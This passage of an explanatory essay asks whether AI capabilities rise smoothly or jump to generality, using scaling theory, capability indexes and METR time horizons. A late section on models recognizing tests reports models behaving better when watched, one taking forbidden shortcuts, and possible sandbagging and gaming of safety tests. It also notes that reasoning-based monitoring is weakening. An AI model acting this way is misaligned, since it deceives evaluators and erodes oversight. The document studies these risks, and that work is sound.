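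Someone must also think of the ability in advance and collect examples of it. This is easy for school mathematics but harder for an ability that nobody has seen in a machine. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to agents. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the most anyone can predict about a single expensive run may be its chance of success.

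### How small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

The loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly, if there are enough of them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and a model learns the most useful ones first.

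Let the kth most useful skill be needed in a fraction of cases proportional to

1 / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss that it could still remove is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, which is a smooth curve of the kind that developers observe. With α = 1, the numbers work out as follows.

| Skills learned | Cases that need a skill the model lacks | Share of all cases fixed by the latest skill |
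|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006% |

Every skill arrives in a single jump, but the hundredth moves the total so little that no one would notice it.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial set of 500 small puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. In each puzzle, a network had to work out the parity of three particular bits. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, but at different times, so its average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more puzzles, roughly in order from most to least common.

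Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts for tokens that require only one skill. On most tokens, it dropped at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens depend on many skills, as a person's height depends on many genes. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any smooth curve could be the sum of jumps too small to see.

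Later theories keep the idea of separate skills but describe differently how models learn them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses assumptions about the data to derive a similar division into subtasks, but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original theory predicts well how the loss depends on model size, but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training.

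If something like this theory is true, a smooth curve of loss or of a broad index of ability is weak evidence that no important ability has appeared suddenly. A skill's effect on the loss depends on how often it helps predict text, which may have little to do with its effects in the world. The ability to plan a long research project would help predict very few of the words on the internet, so a model could acquire it all at once and the loss would hardly change.

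### Has any jump been general?

Most of the jumps in these experiments affected one skill. A transformer that has grokked addition modulo 113 has dials sized for that task, and it would need new ones to add modulo 97. The Pythia models learned their skills at separate times, and models learned even a single artificial task bit by bit. The jump on MMLU covered many school subjects, but it came mainly from models learning to answer in the right form.

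Krakauer and colleagues think a sudden gain on a test has little to do with intelligence. They reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a system forms new and simpler internal descriptions that let it do more with less. The dials would be a reasonable candidate, since a few angles replace thousands of memorized sums. But a pocket calculator also contains many efficient methods, and they do not call it intelligent, because it cannot adapt one method to a new purpose or find an analogy between two of them. They define emergent intelligence as the use of such descriptions across a broad range of problems, and regard this as unproven in language models.

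Induction heads are the closest example of a sudden jump in general ability. They form during a short part of training, work on names and symbols that were not in the training data, and improve the model's predictions in almost any text that repeats itself. They also partly explain why a user can teach a language model a new format by showing it a few examples. But transformers with only two layers have induction heads and can do very little else. Models with induction heads range from toys to the strongest systems in use, so most of the difference in their ability must come from what they learn after these heads form.

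As in the experiments on length generalization, the networks may have been too small to cross a threshold, since nearly all those that researchers examined closely had well under a billion weights. Induction heads also show that ordinary training can assemble a mechanism that handles unfamiliar material, which Ruthenis's argument partly depends on. But his planner would have to do much more than an induction head, which can repeat what followed "Zorbel" last time but cannot work out who Zorbel is or why the name matters to the story.

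## Has the overall ability of AI systems risen smoothly?

Nobody has examined a leading commercial system as closely as researchers examined the small networks in those experiments, but testers have given hundreds of language models the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A system that became general in one jump should suddenly do much better on many benchmarks at once. Checking for such a jump requires a single number for overall ability, which makes sense only if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others.

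### Is there one general ability to measure?

Language models do show this pattern. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the scores of about 100 publicly available models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first sum, which works as a measure of overall ability, captured about 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 percent. The second and third mainly pick out models that are unusually good at reasoning or programming for their overall level.

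Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a similar pattern in 591 models and 12 tests. They call it a general factor, psychologists' term for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test likely to do well on others. They leave open whether the factor in language models reflects intelligence or only accumulated knowledge.

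A general factor can arise without a general mechanism. Large cities have more dentists, buses and restaurants than small ones because they have more people, and a model trained with more data and computing power may likewise pick up more of every skill. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many unrelated skills can produce a general factor if each test draws on many of them. If every test uses a random 80 percent of the same thousand skills, scores on any two tests will correlate at about 0.8. The general factor is therefore as consistent with Michaud and colleagues' theory of many separate skills as with a single capacity, though it justifies using one number as a rough summary.

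### How the capabilities index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models get almost nothing right and later ones get almost everything right. The research group Epoch AI joins many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that each model has an ability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and that the model's expected score is

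1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The table shows the formula's predictions for three imaginary benchmarks with a = 0.2.

| Model's ability | Benchmark of difficulty 130 | Difficulty 150 | Difficulty 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |
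| 170 | 99.97% | 98% | 50% |

No single benchmark here can rank all five models reliably, but together they can, because each covers a stretch where the others barely change.

Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, because the formula does not determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. Other scores can move when new results come in. An early table had Gemini 3 Pro at 154 and GPT-5.2 at 152, but a later page, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, has them at 153 and 155, so a difference of two or three points means little.

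### How METR measures time horizons

METR's scale has a more concrete unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's results. If h is the agent's time horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

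1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and b = 1, an agent would succeed on 94 percent of 15-minute tasks, 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It is also an average over very different tasks, so a task's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

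### The record up to late 2026

The table gives some of the main steps on the index, from Epoch's early table.

| Model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135 | 130–140 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 140–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
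| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 152–158 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The earlier pace is uncertain because GPT-3.5's score could fall anywhere in an 18-point range.

Scores have kept rising since. Lee reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best score has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on the index. Both rank above GPT-6 Astra, so they can be at most seven points apart. If one of them had crossed a threshold that made it far more capable, the other must have crossed it too.

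Time horizons have grown faster than METR first expected. The table shows how its estimate of the doubling time has changed.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January figure comes from METR (2026). The latest comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who report horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

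Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by comparing eight growth curves on four measures of ability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve only to data from before a cutoff date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. This guards against curves that fit the past well only because they are flexible.

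Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models are language models that developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

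This is the clearest break in the record, and there is a theoretical reason to expect one, because a transformer that writes more can solve more kinds of problem. But earlier models could also reason in writing when users asked them to. Developers began using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so nobody can say which change mattered most. Several smooth, upward-bending curves also predicted results well on individual measures. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it did so at one moment.

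The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that sped up rely mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. A jump in general ability should not depend so much on whether answers are easy to check.

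### Claude Mythos Preview

The largest apparent leap by a single model came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organizations. In the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic estimated how much its progress had sped up on its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. The pace had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. The later starting point leaves only two months of progress to measure, so one strong model can raise that estimate sharply.

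Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. Its system card compares Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview with a straight line through the company's earlier leading models, which rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was one point above it, within the normal error.

Opus 4.7 does not show that the Mythos leap was a fluke. Leaked information described Mythos as part of a new class of models larger than the Opus class, so the gain may have come from size. If so, the leap was between two distant points on a curve, and a smaller model like Opus 4.7 would fall back toward the old trend line. The two models also came out too close together for Mythos to have helped much in building Opus 4.7.

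Mythos Preview stood out most in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who had seen little difference between the two models had often relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models were close to the maximum score.

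It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws discovered was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used code library that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The number of flaws found may therefore not have jumped relative to the effort spent looking for them.

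The same distinction matters for METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI doing AI research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need to double the pace. Her reasoning goes like this:

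1. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. To double the overall pace, software must improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Software progress depends on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor must become four to nine times as productive.
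3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's very uncertain figure. If that figure is roughly right, a huge increase in research labor only doubled the pace of progress. This looks more like steady progress with rapidly growing inputs than a sudden improvement in what each unit of effort achieves.

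### Uneven abilities within one system

A single score does not show how widely a model's ability varies between tasks. Even within the index, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics but 164 for software engineering. The gaps are wider in ordinary work, where tasks are less clearly defined and a computer often cannot check the result.

Epoch's staff tested this on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent of the available marks. In November, Hong found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first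 attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar differences inside the company. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

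These figures are far below what METR's longest horizons would suggest. With b = 1, the earlier formula gives an agent with a 27-hour horizon a 90 percent success rate on three-hour tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task agents can complete 80 percent of the time. The lengths that forecasters estimate from index scores are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The comparison relies on extrapolated horizons, so it does not show that METR's own measurements are wrong. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

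METR also found that horizons in other fields grow exponentially but start from different levels. This fits the continuum view well, since it suggests that many abilities are improving together while some remain far behind. The different starting levels also make any claim about when "AI" reached a given level misleading, because the date depends heavily on the kind of work.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent does paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's success rate is nearly double Opus 4.8's, but it still failed on more than four projects in five.

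### How much depends on the ruler?

Whether that doubling counts as a big step depends on the scale. In the formula behind the capabilities index, steps are equal if they multiply the odds of success by the same amount. By that rule, going from 8.3 to 15.8 percent is the same size as going from 50 to about 67 percent, and smaller than the earlier step from 2.5 to 8.3 percent. Measured by the number of projects finished, the later step is larger than the earlier one.

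The same problem affects the whole record. A rise from 12 to 50 percent on a benchmark counts as equal on the index to a rise from 50 to 88 percent because the index's designers chose a curve with that property. Other curves could fit the scores about as well but would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. A straight line on the index is therefore partly a result of that choice.

Time horizons are measured in hours, but it is unclear whether equal increases in hours represent equal increases in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was about one and a quarter doublings, roughly twice the usual progress for that length of time. People take disproportionately longer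 as tasks get harder, so time horizons could grow exponentially even if ability rose steadily.

Benchmarks can also make progress appear to speed up. Designers usually write new ones to separate the best models of the day, and many benchmarks released from 2024 on tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers were training reasoning models to have. METR's tasks come from several collections, and at around the same time the best models were moving from a collection of very short tasks to one of longer tasks. If longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, constant progress would look faster after the move. The index and the time horizon may therefore have bent upward together partly for similar reasons, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

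A smooth change of scale can turn a gradual speed-up into a straight line, but it cannot remove a real jump in ability, though it can make the jump look small. Claims that AI is on an exponential curve therefore depend more on the choice of scale than do claims that a particular model is far ahead of every earlier one.

A test with too few hard tasks can also hide a jump in ability. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap that would take over a year to cover even if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months. A sizable jump could therefore have occurred without METR being able to confirm it.

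### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines how often technology jumps, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain. By this measure, chess programs jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem rare. AI Impacts had verified about five and knew of other likely cases, but had not finished counting at the time.

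In a later investigation, the group found ten events that were each equal to more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The researchers searched for likely jumps, so we can conclude from these counts that large jumps happen, but not how often a typical technology has one.

Ten years of progress is also a strange standard for a jump in a field that moves as fast as AI. At 14 points a year, about the pace of Anthropic's earlier trend line, a ten-year jump would be 140 points on the capabilities index, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A two-year jump would be only 28 points but could change what AI can do in many jobs. Past technologies are therefore a reason to doubt very large jumps, but they are weaker evidence about smaller jumps that would still matter.

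AI Impacts leaves out cases where a measure rises from zero, because the first of anything, even a new brand of scooter, is an infinite improvement on none. Someone could argue that general intelligence will be such a case, since there will be no earlier general systems to compare it with. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also raise some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to make a profit, and that these measures rarely jump. One exception is the energy explosives release per kilogram, which was an established measure long before the first atomic bombs raised it thousands of times over.

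Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, so whoever finds it will make a huge advance at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things without causing such jumps. Anyone who expects a jump in AI needs a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple, or that a simple method would be useful as soon as someone found it. Ruthenis offers an argument of this kind, but we can use historical frequencies only to judge how surprising his conclusion would be.

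### What would a jump to generality look like?

If a system acquired the kind of ability Deutsch or Ruthenis has in mind and could use it well, its scores should rise sharply on tests with little in common, including some its developers had not trained it for. Its weakest areas should improve the most, since it could now work out methods for tasks it had lacked the skills for. The gain should persist in later systems of similar size, and extra computing power or research effort should not be enough to explain it.

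Reasoning models come closest to a sudden jump in overall ability. Their gain lasted and appeared on several measures. But it was strongest on tasks where computers can check the answers and did not appear on WeirdML, and the models' weakest areas have not caught up. Two years later, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests, according to Newsroom America. Mythos Preview was only a few months ahead of its trend, and its lead was clearest in one field.

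The record up to December 2026 therefore shows no jump to generality. This counts against the idea that some released model crossed a threshold and quickly became much better at everything. It is weaker evidence against a threshold that no model has reached, or one whose effects appear slowly. Deutsch could also attribute any unevenness to missing knowledge.

Epoch's work tasks could provide better evidence than another record on the index. If a new model met the employee standard in graphic design, research planning and data analysis all at once, after its predecessor had failed at all three, the improvement would be hard to explain as the usual progress on separate skills. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had not trained the model on such work.

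## Would a threshold give warning before it was crossed?

On the continuum view, weaker versions of a dangerous ability come first, and testers can measure them. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 200 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 200 hours in a little over ten months, and until then testers would see them complete increasingly large parts of such projects. People would have some warning, though ten months is not long and the figure is rough because horizons differ so much between kinds of work.

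On the threshold view, a system's scores below the threshold come from fixed skills, so they can rise for years without showing how close the threshold is. A reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gave an example that fits the extreme case. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, so the forecast gives no warning despite being correct every time.

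On the intermediate view, a threshold can give warning, but only to people who know what to measure. Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium, which raised k, the multiplication factor from the earlier fission example. When k is below 1 and a steady source supplies neutrons, their number settles at 1/(1 − k) times what it would be without the uranium. That is 10 times at k = 0.9, 20 times at 0.95 and 100 times at 0.99. The reciprocal of the count therefore falls in a straight line as k rises, and reaches zero at k = 1. By plotting a similar quantity as the pile grew, the team predicted almost exactly which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. They knew what to plot because they had a theory of the reaction, and nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence.

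### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky argues that no sign will ever produce general agreement that AGI is near. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so they see only other people looking calm.

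Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. The alarm still gets people out of the building, because everyone who hears it knows that the others hear it too, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish. He thinks there will be plenty of evidence that general AI is close, but never a signal that lets everyone act on it without that worry.

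A threshold might be crossed without warning partly because experts judge timing badly. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Yudkowsky adds that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges how close it is by what they know themselves. Researchers also judge difficulty by their current tools, which can improve quickly. In 2017 a student could do in a week most of what the whole field of neural networks could do five years earlier.

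Fermi's case also shows that warning can spread unevenly. By the last months he had the theory and the neutron counts, while most of the world learned about nuclear energy from headlines about Hiroshima. If AI has a threshold of this kind, a few people inside one company might recognize it in advance and have trouble convincing anyone else.

People can always dispute what a milestone means, so milestones don't work as an alarm. Yudkowsky thinks the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion mostly taught people that a computer can play chess well without general methods. He took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were more general, but accepted that others could say Go had turned out to be easy. Skeptics will often be right to say this, because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.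 *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has since passed the Turing test, created art and driven cars, all of which people had proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, but there was still no wide agreement that it was.

Yudkowsky expected that people would not feel free to say AGI was ten years away until very near the end, if ever. People now publicly predict it even sooner. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Yudkowsky was right that people would not agree, but either the end is near or he was too pessimistic about what they would be willing to say in public.

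His argument is about agreement, though, and a sign can be informative without convincing everyone. The argument also applies whether general intelligence is a sharp threshold or a continuum, since people can ignore a steady rise as easily as they can miss a jump. One commenter observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. People could likewise choose a sign in advance and practice responding to it, which is roughly what policy thresholds are for.

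### A weak general intelligence

Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that the evidence would be poor. A system whose general mechanism had just formed would still do nearly everything with its older, fixed skills, so from outside it would look like a strong narrow system. Researchers experimenting on it would mostly learn about those skills. A safety technique that did not address the new mechanism would seem the most efficient option, and would keep working until the mechanism took control.

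A made-up example shows how hard such a mechanism could be to detect. Suppose a system's fixed skills solve 60 percent of the tasks in a benchmark. Its general mechanism switches on for only 2 percent of tasks and solves half of those that the fixed skills cannot. This raises the score by 0.4 percentage points. On a test with 1,000 tasks, chance typically moves the score by about 1.5 points, so the increase would be easy to miss.

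But suppose testers could collect 1,000 tasks that the fixed skills cannot solve. The system would then solve about ten of them, while a purely narrow system would solve none. Testers could therefore detect even a weak general intelligence, but they would need to know which tasks are beyond a model's fixed skills. Ruthenis thinks nobody can tell, because nobody knows how far those skills extend.

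cfoster0 suggests that any threshold may be so low that AI crossed it long ago. If so, experiments on today's models are already experiments on general intelligence, and their lessons may well apply to stronger models. In Ruthenis's picture, language models have not crossed the threshold, but the two possibilities would look much the same from the outside.

### Precursor skills

The most direct sign that a model is nearing a new ability is progress on the skills that ability requires. To carry out a major cyberattack, for example, a model might have to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, move through a network and avoid detection. Testers can measure each of these skills separately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading systems in fields that include cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

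Testers choose precursor skills by thinking about how a person would do the job, so they could miss a system that does it another way. Precursor skills can also appear too early to serve as a useful warning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined that human-level AI requires three traits that developers achieve one at a time. By the time they achieve the third, the first two are probably far above human level. Tests of the first two would have given a warning years earlier, and people might have stopped paying attention. The third trait could then turn a system with one crippling weakness into one that is superhuman in most respects.

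### Success on a few of many attempts

A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed occasionally. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of success per attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
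| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If a model's odds of success at a task double every month, its success rate takes about ten months to rise from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. Someone who makes a thousand attempts at the start would therefore probably see at least one success about ten months before the model succeeds half the time.

Repeated testing gives no warning if the chance of success stays near zero and then jumps, as it sometimes did in the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied. If a model fails a thousand times in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its chance of success is below about 0.3 percent. A chance that small could still matter if users make millions of attempts. Testers must also be able to check each attempt safely and with little effort, which is easy for a mathematics problem but hard for a plan to take over a company.

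### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

Deutsch and Ruthenis would expect a general mind to cope with problems unlike any it has met, so this sign comes closest to what they mean by generality. ARC-AGI-3 tests it with small games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the benchmark saturated in September 2026 after the company's GPT-6 Astra did very well on it. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, saw real progress toward generalization but did not claim that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales pointed out that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence.

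A test of transfer can give a false alarm if the tasks are more familiar than they seem. Developers may train on similar games, and a model that has learned a hundred games may already have every skill the next one requires. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring the model to do something truly original, but then the test may miss all but the strongest general intelligences.

An AI's success on Hassabis's "Einstein Test" would come far too late to serve as a warning. As 程 (2026) describes the test in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an AI would receive only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and would have to make Einstein's 1905 discoveries, including special relativity, on its own. Nearly every physicist alive in 1905 failed to do this, though they were all generally intelligent, so an AI could also be generally intelligent long before it passed.

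### Signs inside the network

Internal measures could in principle show a mechanism forming while test scores stay flat, as they did for the dials in Nanda and colleagues' arithmetic network. Ruthenis suggests doing the same for general intelligence: run a detector throughout training, stop as soon as it finds the mechanism, and study the weak system that results. He warns that even this system might be dangerous. The detector would have to do several difficult things:

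1. recognize the mechanism without a finished example to compare it with
2. distinguish it from a large collection of fixed skills that produces similar answers
3. find it while it still controls very little of what the system does
4. check the network often enough to catch the change

The interpretability research from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier falls well short of this. Baherwani and colleagues could trace sudden gains to particular attention heads only after the gains had happened, and each was in a narrow skill. Researchers also usually derive progress measures like those for the dials from fully trained networks. Most of the Pythia copies were 1,000 training steps apart, so they could miss the important change, which Ruthenis thinks might take only a few steps.

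Researchers could try to find the mechanism in a small model and then look for it in larger ones. This works for induction heads, which form in many transformers of different sizes. But if general intelligence forms only in very large models, researchers will have no small example to study. A detector could also miss a mechanism that works in an unexpected way. For instance, Ruthenis expects a tool that recognizes a model's existing methods of deception to fail once the model can invent new ones.

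### When models recognize tests

We detect precursor skills, rare successes and transfer by watching what a model does, so they are weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Models often say that they recognize a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied behaved differently in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, and that they did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the true purpose of the test or a false one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions.

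*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when it knew about the test. It took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one task, but in 7 percent when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. Test results can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, so testers cannot apply a standard correction.

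These experiments tested models' behavior rather than their abilities. A model that deliberately did badly on ability tests would be a worse problem, because it could hide several signs at once. Testers can look for this in the model's written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

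### Is general intelligence already here?

People disagree about whether AI has already crossed the threshold, which suggests that crossing it doesn't produce unmistakable signs. In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. At Davos that January, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" it, as Kahn reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026).

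Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people. According to Johnson, they describe three levels of evidence: holding an adequate conversation, performing like an expert in several fields, and making revolutionary discoveries. They say the best models have reached the first two, and that we do not require the third of most people. For example, in a March 2025 test, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

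Hassabis sets a higher standard. He wants a system with all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. No individual has all of these, so he is in effect comparing one system with our whole species. He also listed what was missing: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Chen and colleagues could accept the whole list and keep their conclusion. For example, some people with brain injuries can no longer form lasting memories but can still reason about many subjects.

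Progress since then has not settled the matter. Hassabis said at Davos that posing an important conjecture is much harder than proving one. Williams recounts that Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman said it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and would not formally declare that OpenAI had achieved it. Walsh told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

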